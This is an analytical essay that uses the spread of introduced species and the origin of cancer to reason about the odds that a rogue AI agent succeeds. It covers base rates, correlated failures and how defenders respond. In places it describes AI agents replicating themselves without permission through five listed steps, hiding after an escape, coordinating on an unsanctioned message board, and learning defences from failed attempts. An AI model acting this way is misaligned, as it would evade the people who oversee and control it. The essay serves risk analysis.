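# What introduced species and cancer suggest about the odds that a rogue AI succeeds

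## The question, and the arithmetic of many small chances

An introduced species is one that people have carried outside its native range, on purpose or by accident, and that has turned up in the wild there. Under the tens rule, a disputed rule of thumb in ecology, about 1 in 100 introduced species becomes a pest. A single cell is far less likely to found a tumour, because it must first collect several improbable changes, and almost no cell ever does. Yet a person's lifetime chance of getting cancer is high. *On evolutionary origin of cancer* explains that a body has so many cells, and lives so long, that even a very unlikely event has a real chance of happening in one of them. The biologist Vincent Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that one such cell is enough.

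These two facts suggest different things about AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Companies already run agents in large numbers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which applies population ecology to AI, reports that OpenAI recently set roughly 10,000 of them to work at once on a single mathematical problem. Some agents may act against the people they serve. The biology can be read to suggest that nearly all of those will fail, or that one will succeed if there are enough of them.

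A single AI agent could be very unlikely to take control of the world even if at least one agent is almost certain to go rogue. A reader makes the first claim in the comments under *The bullseye framework*, an essay against the view that AI will doom humanity. The reader argues that an agent would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, to gain control, which is extremely unlikely because specialisation brings such large gains. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* makes the second claim, saying that unless people change course, someone's copy of a superintelligent AI, somewhere, is "basically guaranteed" to go rogue.

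### Terms

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that ended in a given outcome, used as a starting estimate for a new case. It depends heavily on where the count begins. The tens rule gives 1 in 100 for species already in the wild and 1 in 10 for those that have formed self-sustaining populations.

A unit is one member of the population: a species introduction, a cell, or a running AI agent. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines, processes or individual calls to a model. A controller and its internal subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. A stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not count until it is running and can help bring in more units. Other researchers count queries, but applying a rate per query to a number of agents requires knowing how many queries each agent handles.

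A stage is a step that a unit has to pass on the way to the outcome. The per-unit success rate, p, is the probability that one unit passes every stage. It equals the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the unit passed the earlier ones. Crawley and Tanaka list five steps for an agent trying to set up another agent without permission: find an opportunity, get access, acquire the model and computing power, configure the new system, and check that it works. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance of success, p would be 1 in 100,000. If each had a 1 in 2 chance, p would be 1 in 32, about 3,000 times higher. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly a p measured on last year's agents could become outdated.

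A rogue AI is an AI agent that pursues ends its operators did not authorise and would stop if they could. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a narrower definition, calling an autonomous system potentially rogue if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. A feeble agent that copies itself to a server and is deleted an hour later meets only the first definition. The broader definition is more useful for estimating base rates because it includes such failures.

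### A defector and an invader

Cancer and introduced species also model different things. The cells of a body share rules about when to divide, when to die, how to split up work and resources, and how to look after their surroundings. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as cheating on those rules in a way that benefits the cheating cell. They do not mean that the cheating is an evolved strategy, and the cell needs no plan. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for AI risk, calls a cancer cell "not an external enemy". The body made it, feeds it and may treat it as its own.

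Rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes on Guam, two of the same essay's examples, came from outside in small numbers. An invader has to find food and mates in an unfamiliar environment, but the native species may have no defence against it.

An AI agent that runs on a company's own servers and misuses the passwords and permissions it was given resembles the cancer cell. An agent loose on strangers' computers, where it has to find computing power and avoid notice, resembles the snake. The same AI could go through both stages, and its chance of success would then be the chance of defecting undetected inside the company multiplied by the chance of then surviving outside it. In that case, neither biological rate alone would be the right one to use.

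### The chance of at least one success

Let n be the number of units. Each fails with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, meaning that the fate of one gives no information about the fate of another, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of successes, the average over many imagined repetitions, is np.

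| Per-unit success rate p | Units n | Expected successes np | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 99.3% |

The figure of 63% turns up twice because, when p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so the result depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. When one success is expected, the chance of none is 37%, and when three are expected, it is about 5%. With a one-in-a-million chance each, OpenAI's 10,000 agents would have about a 1% chance of at least one success.

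The first three rows show the cancer argument in simplified form, and the last two show what the tens rule would imply for a region that keeps receiving new species. Even when each unit has a low chance of success, it can be nearly certain that at least one in the population will succeed. So we can't tell whether a rogue agent will succeed if we know only that most of them fail.

AI developers face the same arithmetic when they test models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing a harmful response. They define the aggregate risk as one minus the product of the probabilities that each response is harmless, which is the formula above with a different p for each unit. They worry that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million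 produces a harmful response, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding none, while a billion queries would produce about a thousand.

### Shared causes

The table assumes that units succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely for copies of one AI model. The copies have the same weights, so they share any weakness. The weights are a shared cause, meaning a factor that makes many units succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all copies succeed or all fail, so the chance of a success stays at p however many copies run. If p is one in a million, the chance of a success among ten million copies is still one in a million, compared with 99.995% in the table. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated.

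A shared cause does not change the expected number of successes, which is still ten, because once in a million times all ten million units succeed together. It makes trouble rarer but far larger when it comes. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, points out that scattered misbehaviour gives developers a chance to notice the rate rising, whereas correlated misbehaviour could be catastrophic without any warning signs.

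Mixing models from different companies helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

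The same researchers ran a hiring simulation that directly tests the at-least-one formula. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms choose independently, only 0.75^20 of applicants, about 0.3%, should get no interviews. When each firm instead ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. The formula was wrong by a factor of about sixty, even though the firms looked separate. Ranking résumés is very different from escaping control, so the 20% figure should not be used as an estimate for rogue AI. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counts of providers or model families can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

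Biologists have to make the same correction. Lynch explains that if four related species rarely get cancer because their common ancestor evolved some protection, they count as one observation rather than four.

But units can also help each other, which raises the odds that at least one succeeds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. If agents pool what they learn, p rises with n, and multiplying a lone agent's success rate by the number of agents understates the danger.

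Then there are the defenders, who learn too. *Safety Cases* includes the at-least-one formula as a "naive model" and objects that developers will react to failed attempts. Suppose they switch everything off the first time they catch a serious one. What matters then is whether a success comes before a catch, and if attempts are otherwise independent, that probability is

P(success) / [P(catch) + P(success)]

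with no n in it. Let an attempt succeed one time in a million and let developers catch one attempt in a hundred. The risk levels off at about 1 in 10,000, even if attempts could go on for ever. The catch is that an attempt that fails unnoticed may teach an AI how the defences work, so the next attempt may have better odds. The framework suggests allowing for this by giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The calculation also assumes that developers really would switch everything off.

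### Uncertainty about p

So far we have treated p as known, but for AI it is a guess, and the kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose there is an even chance that p is zero for every unit, perhaps because one stage is beyond all current models, and an even chance that it is 2 in a million. The average is still 1 in a million, as in the table, but ten million units now give about a 50% chance of success. Success is almost certain if p is 2 in a million and impossible if p is zero, so adding more units cannot raise the overall chance above 50%.

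If instead half the units have no chance and the other half have 2 in a million each, the average is again 1 in a million, but ten million independent units still give a 99.995% chance of at least one success. Doubt that applies to all the units at once therefore changes the answer a great deal, while variation between them hardly matters. Anyone who argues directly from "there will be very many agents" to "one will surely succeed" is assuming, without saying so, that there is no such shared doubt.

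Experience can reduce the doubt, but slowly. If we start from the even chance above, a thousand units without a success would barely change the probability of the dangerous world, and a million would lower it to about 12%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) explains that confidence that a failure rate is below some small number ε takes at least 1/ε trials, so a carmaker who wants to show fewer than one crash per hundred million miles has to drive at least that far. Jones and colleagues partly got round this by measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure and extrapolating from the worst ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on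 rare ones, nobody can forecast the rare behaviour from the common inputs alone.

### One unit, any unit, and the size of the harm

The species lists and the odds for a single cell are the most direct evidence about p, the chance that a given unit succeeds. The chance that at least one unit succeeds also depends on the number of units (n), on shared causes, and on how defenders respond. Success rates don't measure how much harm one success does.

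Which number matters depends on how much harm one success would do. If each success is a nuisance that people can repair, such as a hijacked server, the expected number of successes, np, is a fair guide to the total damage. If one success would cause irreversible, worldwide harm, the chance of at least one matters more, because a second would add little. Humanity survives millions of tumours every year because a tumour nearly always dies with its host, whereas an introduced pest can establish itself across a continent permanently.

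People who worry about rogue AI often have a worldwide threat in mind. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged every server after an AI went rogue. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. Their agreement is evidence of what informed people found plausible, but the essay leaves the outcome open. It says the outcome would depend critically on what opposition the AI faced, including whether other AIs were still running.

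## Species lists: how often introduced species establish and do harm

The tens rule started with records of plants and animals in Britain. Ecologists usually trace it to *The analysis and modelling of British invasions* (1986), by Mark Williamson and K. C. Brown. Williamson developed the idea in *Invaders, weeds and the risk from genetically modified organisms* (1993) and restated it with Alastair Fitter in *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996).

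The tens rule divides the process into four stages. A species is imported when people bring it into a country, perhaps for a garden or a farm. It becomes introduced when it escapes or someone releases it, established when it forms a self-sustaining population, and a pest when it does harm. About one in ten species at each stage reaches the next, so of 1,000 imported species, about 100 are introduced, 10 become established, and 1 becomes a pest.

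Williamson allowed anything from 5% to 20% for each of the three steps, and the range widens when the steps are multiplied together. At 5% a step, 1 imported species in 8,000 becomes a pest, and at 20%, 1 in 125 does.

The 10% figure has no theory behind it. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018) complain in *Tens Rule* that ecologists simply picked it to express the idea that most non-native species fail. The data were also thin, because the original analysis concentrated on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia, according to *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024).

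Williamson and Fitter themselves listed exceptions to the rule, including insects released to control a pest, which succeed more often than the rule implies. Biologists choose these insects because they attack the pest, and release them where it is plentiful. A beetle that arrives in a load of timber comes without either advantage. So the 10% describes, at best, species that nobody prepared for their new home. AI agents fit that description poorly, since developers train them to work on the kinds of computers where a rogue agent would have to survive.

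As early as 1993, Williamson applied the rule to genetically modified organisms, which then had hardly any record in the wild. Governments can also use the rule. In *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe*, Jeschke (2011) explains that officials deciding whether to pay for border controls need to know what fraction of introduced species will become invasive, because their cost-benefit models depend on it. If the true fraction is ten times the assumed one, the models will badly undervalue the controls.

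### What later counts found

*Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) was the first large test to contradict the tens rule. It covered all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent, and traced which had been introduced to the other, which of those had established, and which had then spread. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread. Roughly a quarter of introduced species therefore became invasive, in the sense of spreading, where the tens rule predicts 1%. Success rates did not clearly differ between the two directions, which counts against an old belief that Eurasian species are exceptionally good invaders.

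Only about 5% of the native vertebrates were ever introduced to the other continent. About 1 in 80 of all the native species became invasive there, compared with 1 in 4 of those introduced. An estimate for rogue AI could likewise start from every running agent or only from those that have already got loose. Jeschke and Strayer conclude that controlling invasive vertebrates means limiting introductions, because a species that has been introduced has such good odds of becoming invasive.

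*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found even higher rates worldwide, with 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds establishing. Of the established species, 63% of the mammals and 34% of the birds had become invasive. Multiplying these averages suggests that about half of introduced mammals and a sixth of introduced birds became invasive. But Jeschke had no worldwide data on how many individuals people introduced or how often (propagule pressure), so mammals may be better invaders than birds, or people may have tried harder to establish them.

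In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) searched the journals for tests of six well-known hypotheses. They found 74 tests of the tens rule, 50 of them about the step from introduced to established. They counted a test as supporting the rule if the success rate was between 5% and 20%, which was Williamson's own range, and as evidence against it if the rate was above 25%. They scored the rest as undecided. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule. Support was weakest for vertebrates, but even for plants and invertebrates, no more than half of the tests supported it.

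Of the other five hypotheses, the three that did best all concern how an invader interacts with its new surroundings. One of them, enemy release, holds that species thrive abroad because they have left their enemies behind, and 54% of its tests supported it. The two hypotheses about the place alone did badly. Only 29% of tests supported the idea that ecosystems with more species resist invaders better, and only one of nine supported the idea that islands are especially vulnerable. An overview of the field, *Biological Invasions*, attributes most failures to harsh environments or resistance from native species, which also depend on which species arrives where. A species' success rate therefore varies from place to place. If AI agents are similar, a p measured on one company's servers may be a poor guide to p on another's.

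The best-supported of the six hypotheses was invasional meltdown, the idea that invaders already present make it easier for others to follow, which 77% of its 30 tests supported. If it is right, each success raises the odds for later arrivals, as when AI agents pool what they learn. But the share of supporting tests was 41 percentage points lower in the more recent half than in the earlier half. Jeschke and colleagues mention several reasons why support for a hypothesis can fade, including that journals prefer positive results while an idea is new and that researchers first notice an effect in the organisms where it is strongest.

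Jeschke and Pyšek averaged the success rates from 102 tests in 65 publications, because counting the tests for and against the tens rule doesn't give the actual rate. More than 40% of introduced species established, and more than 30% of established species spread. Jeschke and Pyšek treated harm separately rather than as a stage, because some species, such as parasites, can do damage as soon as they arrive. About 25% of established species and about 16% of introduced species did significant harm, whereas the rule implies that 1% of introduced species do.

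Around 51% of vertebrates passed each step, compared with 24% of plants and 23% of invertebrates. More than half of the tests that covered a single group were about vertebrates, which raises the overall averages. Jeschke and Pyšek propose replacing the tens rule with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for everything else. They admit that the new rules have no theory behind them either. They propose no new number for harm, because the studies are few and define harm in too many ways. Their figure for how many established invertebrates do harm, for example, comes from four tests.

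Multiplying these averages across stages can also give the wrong answer. If 40% of introduced species establish and 25% of established species do harm, then 10% of introduced species should do harm, but the measured figure is 16%. The rates come from different studies of different species, so their product need not match the measured rate. The same problem would arise if someone calculated p by multiplying an AI agent's chance of escaping in one test by a different model's chance of surviving outside in another.

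The largest count for plants is Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species. They define the invasion rate as the share of established species with negative impacts. It averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents, and ranged from 7.2% to 33.8% among places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species. Rates were higher on islands than on mainlands. They were also higher in the tropics than in other climates, although many ecologists had expected species-rich tropical ecosystems to resist invaders.

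*Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center, suggests a "twenties rule" for plants. The average for the northeastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces is 11.1%, so the old tens rule still works there. People who check the rule only in that region can therefore think it is right, even though it is wrong for most of the world.

| Source | Species | Introduced species that established | Established species that went further |
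|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | All | 10% | 10% became pests |
| Jeschke and Strayer | Vertebrates, between Europe and North America | About 50% | About 50% spread |
| Jeschke | Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% became invasive |
| Jeschke | Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% became invasive |
| Jeschke and Pyšek | All groups | Over 40% | Over 30% spread; about 25% did harm |
| Pfadenhauer and Bradley | Plants | Not measured | 17% (countries) to 25% (continents) did harm |

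### Failures that nobody recorded

Williamson disputed the high figures from the later studies because many introductions fail without anyone reporting them. If someone releases six finches and all of them are dead by spring, the species may never get onto a list. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2013), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, compared data on birds in those two places with the figures from an earlier study and concluded that unreported failures make the estimated establishment rate too high. The estimated invasion rate is also too high, because people report species that became invasive more readily than species that did not.

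Suppose the records show 20 introduced bird species, 10 of which established, for a rate of 50%. For the true rate to be 10%, another 80 species would have to have been introduced and failed without being recorded, or four for every one on the list. For mammals, which have a recorded rate of 79%, there would have to be about seven unrecorded failures for every species on the list. That is a lot to miss for large, conspicuous animals, though perhaps less so for cage birds that escape one at a time.

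Two other facts suggest that unrecorded failures only partly explain the high rates. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that records of failed introductions are usually most complete for mammals and birds. If gaps in the records explained the high rates, plants and invertebrates, whose failures are easier to miss, should have the highest rates, but their rates are about half those of vertebrates. This isn't conclusive, because vertebrates could be so much better at invading that the difference outweighs the bias.

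The plant data are harder to dismiss because Pfadenhauer and Bradley start from species that have already established. Failed introductions don't enter their calculation, and they still get averages of 17% and 25%. Some bias may remain, since botanists can overlook an established weed that never leaves one stretch of railway line. Even so, 10% looks too low for plants in most of the world. The share of introduced species that establish is much less certain, and Williamson and his colleagues have a strong point there.

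A list of rogue AI incidents will have the same problem. It will omit agents that tried something, failed and left no trace, so the success rate among known attempts will be higher than the true rate.

### Invasions that have not finished

A second bias makes the rates too low. A species list records the situation at one time, so a plant that established in 1990 and has not yet spread is counted as harmless. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example of a study that measured establishment in a region in the 1990s. Repeating the study today with the same species would give a higher rate, because people would have introduced some of the species that failed again, and a few of those would have established.

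Invasion debt is ecologists' term for the future spread of a region's established non-native species to suitable sites they have not yet reached. In *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024) combined five databases on birds, mammals and plants to find out how long this spread takes. Some of the databases recorded which non-native species live in a region and when they were first seen there. Another listed the species that researchers had found at particular local sites, such as a plot of woodland or a field. Liu and colleagues could then examine how the chance of finding a species at a local site changes with the number of years since it reached the region.

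The chance that an introduced species is present in a habitat generally rises with time, and it is still rising 200 years after introduction, especially for birds and plants. Species reach cropland and cities fastest and natural habitats more slowly. The team used only species first recorded after 1800, so the data go back only about 200 years and can't show when the rise ends. The result shows that many invasions are unfinished, but it doesn't show how many of today's harmless species will become pests, because the team measured whether a species was present and not whether it did harm.

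The bias can be large when introductions are speeding up. Suppose that one established species in five eventually does harm, but only after fifty years. If half of the established species arrived in the last fifty years, a list drawn up today will show a rate of one in ten, which would seem to support the tens rule. Introductions have been accelerating in many places. Jeschke and Strayer found that introductions from Europe to North America peaked in the late nineteenth century, while those in the other direction were still increasing.

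There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Missing failures mostly affect the step from introduced to established, whereas delays most affect the later step from established to harmful. The delays will presumably be much shorter for AI agents than for trees, but a record that covers a few months has the same weakness if an agent can stay hidden for longer than that.

### A low rate and a rising total

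The fullest worldwide count is in *Invasive Alien Species and Their Control* (2023), a report from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments. It counts more than 37,000 species established outside their native range, of which more than 3,500 have documented negative impacts. That is a little under the 10% that the tens rule predicts.

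| Group | Established species with documented harm | Share of the group's established species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

The match may well be a coincidence. The figure for plants is 6%, about a third of the 17% that Pfadenhauer and Bradley found for countries, even though both counts are about harm. Area can't explain the gap, because their rate rises with area and should be higher than 25% worldwide. More likely, the two counts require different evidence of harm. IPBES counts documented impacts and warns that its numbers are probably too low. For most of the 37,000 species, "no documented harm" could mean either that a search found no harm or that nobody has looked.

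The number of harmful alien species rises over time whether 10% or 25% of established species do harm. People now record about 200 new alien species every year. If all of them establish, that adds 20 harmful species a year if 1 in 10 does harm, and 50 if 1 in 4 does. IPBES reports that the number of alien species has been rising for centuries in every region, and expects it to be about 36% higher in 2050 than in 2005 if past trends in trade, travel and land use continue. Because those trends are expected to speed up, it thinks the increase will be larger.

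Even if the tens rule had been exactly right, the world would still be accumulating pests. Harmful species also differ enormously in the damage they do. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example of a single lineage of chytrid fungus that threatens a large number of the world's amphibians, yet it counts as only one species in any percentage.

### From a species to a single arrival

These percentages are shares of species, so they don't give the chance that a single introduction succeeds. A species list has one entry for each species in a region, however many times people introduced it. The starling that failed nine times and established on the tenth would appear as a success, with no record of the nine failures.

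The size of the region matters for the same reason. Jeschke and Pyšek compare Liechtenstein with the United States. A species introduced to both is more likely to find a suitable home somewhere in the United States, because it has more kinds of habitat. This probably also explains part of the difference between Pfadenhauer and Bradley's 17% for countries and 25% for continents, since a plant that does harm in one country counts as harmful for the whole continent. Species-level rates therefore already measure the chance of at least one success.

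We can't work out the odds for a single introduction from a species list alone, because very different odds can produce the same list. Suppose that half the species on a list established, and that people introduced each species ten times. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success. With a hundred attempts per species, each had about a 0.7% chance. But attempts with the same species are not independent, because a tropical frog released in Norway will die every time. In the extreme case, half the species succeed at every attempt and the other half never do, so the average chance per attempt is 50%.

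If the list includes the failures, the share of species that ever succeeded is an upper limit on the chance that a single introduction succeeds, averaged over species. The species-level rate is also the right one for a government deciding whether to allow trade in a new pet or garden plant, since people will go on releasing it for decades. It is of little use for predicting whether one escaped pair of parrots will establish a population.

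In this comparison, a species is more like an AI model than a running agent, because all releases of a species share one biology, as copies of a model share their weights. Applying the 25% rule to each of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on one problem would give 2,500 expected successes, but the species data don't support that number. Running those agents would be more like releasing 10,000 individuals of one species, and the list gives only a single rough estimate of whether that species will ever establish.

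## Introduction records and release experiments: how the number of founders changes the odds

For some introductions, records show how many animals or plants people released and whether the population survived. These records give a better estimate of the odds for a single arrival than a species list does. Propagule pressure covers both the size of each release and the number of releases. Releasing a hundred starlings in one park may not have the same chance of success as releasing ten in each of ten parks, even though the total is the same.

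### Why small groups die out

The simplest reason small groups are more likely to die out is bad luck. The National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) gives the example of a species that breeds once a year, whose members each have a 20% chance of living long enough to breed. In a group of 10, there is an 11% chance that all die before breeding. In a group of 50, the chance is below 0.002%. The small group also faces this risk every year until it grows. If it stayed at 10, it would have about a two-thirds chance of dying out within ten years.

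The survivors must also find mates. Two animals picked at random have an even chance of being the same sex, and a male and a female released into a large forest may never meet.

A bad year affects the whole population at once. A surge in seed-eating insects might cut a plant population's reproduction by 80%, whatever its size, and leave so few plants that ordinary bad luck kills the rest. Fires, floods and ice storms are more extreme, and large numbers protect a population from them less than one might expect. In some models, a population's survival time increases only with the logarithm of its size, so a population of 10,000 lasts about twice as long as one of 100.

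Finally, members of a small group soon have to mate with relatives, which exposes harmful genes that a larger population would mask. But losing genetic variety doesn't always hurt. Argentine ants lost some on their way to California, and the National Research Council describes how they became worse at telling nestmates from strangers. They therefore fought each other less, lived at higher densities and drove out most of the native ant species.

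### A model with births and deaths

A simple model shows how much the number of founders matters when a population can die out only through bad luck. In the model, each individual gives birth at rate b and dies at rate d, with b greater than d, so the population grows on average. Each individual can breed alone, and food and space never run out.

Let q be the probability that one founder's line eventually dies out. The founder either dies before giving birth, with probability d/(b + d), or gives birth first, with probability b/(b + d). Death ends the line. A birth leaves two individuals, and the line then dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². So

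q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] q²

This rearranges to (q − 1)(bq − d) = 0, so q is either 1 or d/b. The chance that the line has died out starts at zero and rises over time to the smaller solution, which is d/b when b is greater than d.

If the founders' lines are independent, all N of them die out with probability (d/b)^N. In the table, d/b is 0.9, meaning nine deaths for every ten births.

| Founders | Chance that the population survives |
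|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

This is the at-least-one formula again, with founders as the units and p equal to 1 − d/b. Nine in ten lone founders leave no surviving line, even though births outnumber deaths. A line is most likely to die out early, because once it has grown to 50 individuals, it is as likely to survive as a group of 50 founders.

If d is equal to or greater than b, the only solution is q = 1, and every line eventually dies out however many founders there are. A large group takes longer to disappear. A thousand animals whose numbers fall by 10% a year will still number about 350 after ten years, and a visitor could easily mistake them for an established population.

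### Low odds and no odds

Suppose people release ten lone founders in ten similar places and all ten fail. This would happen 35% of the time if each founder had a 10% chance of success, and every time if none had any chance, so ten failures hardly help us tell low odds from no odds. Yet a release of 50 founders would almost certainly succeed in the first case and certainly fail in the second. If each founder had a 10% chance, it would take 44 lone releases for the probability that all of them failed to drop below 1%.

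Between 1969 and 1984, Australia's national science agency released dung beetles across the continent to break down cattle dung. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, analysed 391 releases of two species. The agency had screened the beetles for parasites and released them where dung was plentiful, so the sites differed mainly in climate.

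The beetle *Onthophagus gazella* established at 223 of 293 sites. Success depended on the average temperature in the wettest three months and hardly at all on the number of beetles released. All 37 releases at sites that averaged below 15°C failed, however many beetles they included, and all 172 at sites that averaged above 25°C succeeded. The smallest release had 53 beetles, so the data can't show whether five would have been enough at a warm site.

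The beetle *Onitis alexis* established in 46 of 98 releases in Australia, and larger releases succeeded more often. Duncan estimated that a single founder had, on average, a 0.19% chance of leaving a surviving line. Anyone who released these beetles one at a time would see more than 500 failures for each success, and might conclude that the species could not live there. If we apply the average to every site, a release of 60 beetles has about an 11% chance of establishing and a release of 1,000 has about an 85% chance. These figures are rough, because the model was only fairly good at distinguishing successful releases from failed ones, even after rainfall was added.

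An AI agent that has failed every attempt to get out of a secure system could be like either beetle. More failures of the same kind will only slowly show which one it resembles. The cause of the failures may be more informative, as temperature was for *O. gazella*.

When records mix good sites with hopeless ones, the number of founders seems to matter less. If a third of the sites are hopeless, the overall success rate can't rise above two-thirds, however large the releases. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, added this variation to the founder model and found that it lowers the success rate of large groups the most. They expect to see this in most real data, and conclude that unsuitable sites are often the major cause of failure.

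### When founders need each other

A founder's chances often depend on how many others are nearby, which the birth-death model leaves out. In an Allee effect, individuals survive or breed less well when their population is small. If the effect is strong enough, deaths outnumber births below some threshold size, and a group that starts below that threshold will usually die out, even where a larger group would thrive.

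In some parasitic wasps that people release against leaf-eating insects, unmated females produce only sons. When a few of these wasps spread out over a large area, many females never find a mate, so the next generation has too few females and the population can collapse. According to the National Research Council, models of these releases suggest that this problem limited establishment more than changeable conditions or a lack of genetic variety did.

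When there is an Allee threshold, the odds depend on how founders are grouped as well as on their total number. With d/b at 0.9 and no Allee effect, ten separate groups of 5 have the same 99.5% chance of leaving at least one surviving population as a single group of 50. If the threshold is 20, each group of 5 will probably die out, while the group of 50 has a good chance of surviving. An AI agent that can copy itself needs no mate, though it might do better in a group for other reasons.

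When conditions vary a lot, it is safer to spread the founders across several places, because a single storm can wipe out everything in one place. In simulations that the National Research Council describes, many small releases did best under such conditions, while one large release did best when there was an Allee effect and conditions were fairly steady.

It is hard to prove that a wild population has an Allee effect, because bad luck also kills small groups more often than large ones. Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects*, tried to separate Allee effects from bad luck using a leaf beetle that New Zealand uses against an invasive weed. They put patches of potted plants at 30 sites at least 500 metres apart and kept the plants watered. They released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 beetles at each site, with five sites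 for each number. After 19 weeks, they counted a population as established if any offspring had reached the pupal stage.

Eleven populations had died out, all from releases of 16 beetles or fewer. At several sites with only a few beetles, the adults had fed and laid eggs for weeks without producing any pupae. Spiders and mites often ate the eggs and larvae, and a small group may not have laid enough eggs for some to escape. The beetles may also have had trouble finding mates, but the team did not measure mating.

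Luck could still explain a difference in survival, so Williams and colleagues also looked at growth per beetle. Luck alone should leave average growth the same for small and large groups, whereas an Allee effect should lower it for small ones. Growth per beetle was low in the smallest releases, higher in the middle and lower again in the largest, perhaps because the patches ran short of food. That fits an Allee effect, but the evidence is weak, because the fitted curve explained only about 17% of the variation between sites and was only slightly better than a straight line. The analysis also included most of the populations that had died out, so bad luck could have lowered the results for small releases. The team concluded that both luck and an Allee effect were at work. They list four earlier field experiments with insects, two of which found an Allee effect.

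### What controlled releases found

Release experiments can test whether having more founders causes success, because the researcher decides how many each site gets. Memmott, Craze and colleagues ran one in New Zealand with a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect released to control a weed. They chose 55 sites along a 135 km line. They used ten sites for each release size of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects, and five sites for releases of 270.

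Six years later, psyllids were living at 22 of the 55 sites. Larger releases were more likely to have established, although some releases of two or four insects also succeeded. The size of the release mattered only during the first year. The birth-death model predicts something similar, because a population that survives its early period has usually grown too large to die out easily by chance. After that, populations died out for other reasons. Williams and colleagues note that about 30% of the psyllid sites lost their populations because something destroyed the site itself, which no number of founders would have prevented.

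Fish can need even fewer founders. In *How many founders for a biological invasion*, Britton and Gozlan (2013) stocked similar ponds with different numbers of an invasive fish. With eleven pairs, the fish had a better than 95% chance of establishing, but one to five pairs were sometimes enough. If each pair succeeded or failed independently, a 95% chance for eleven pairs would mean about a 24% chance for one. A single pair is a serious risk when the fish is known to be a good invader and the pond suits it.

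The largest review, *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018), covers 56 studies, selected from about 3,000 papers, that statistically tested whether the number of founders, or a stand-in for it, affected establishment. These studies gave 96 results for plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. On average, introductions with more founders were more likely to succeed, and this held in every subset of the data that the team examined. They found no sign that journals had published only the favourable results.

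For 11 experiments, the team could also pool the raw outcomes. Ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishing by about 11, with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if ten founders had a 25% chance, a hundred would have about a 79% chance. The experiments are roughly in line with the birth-death model, which implies at least a tenfold rise in the odds.

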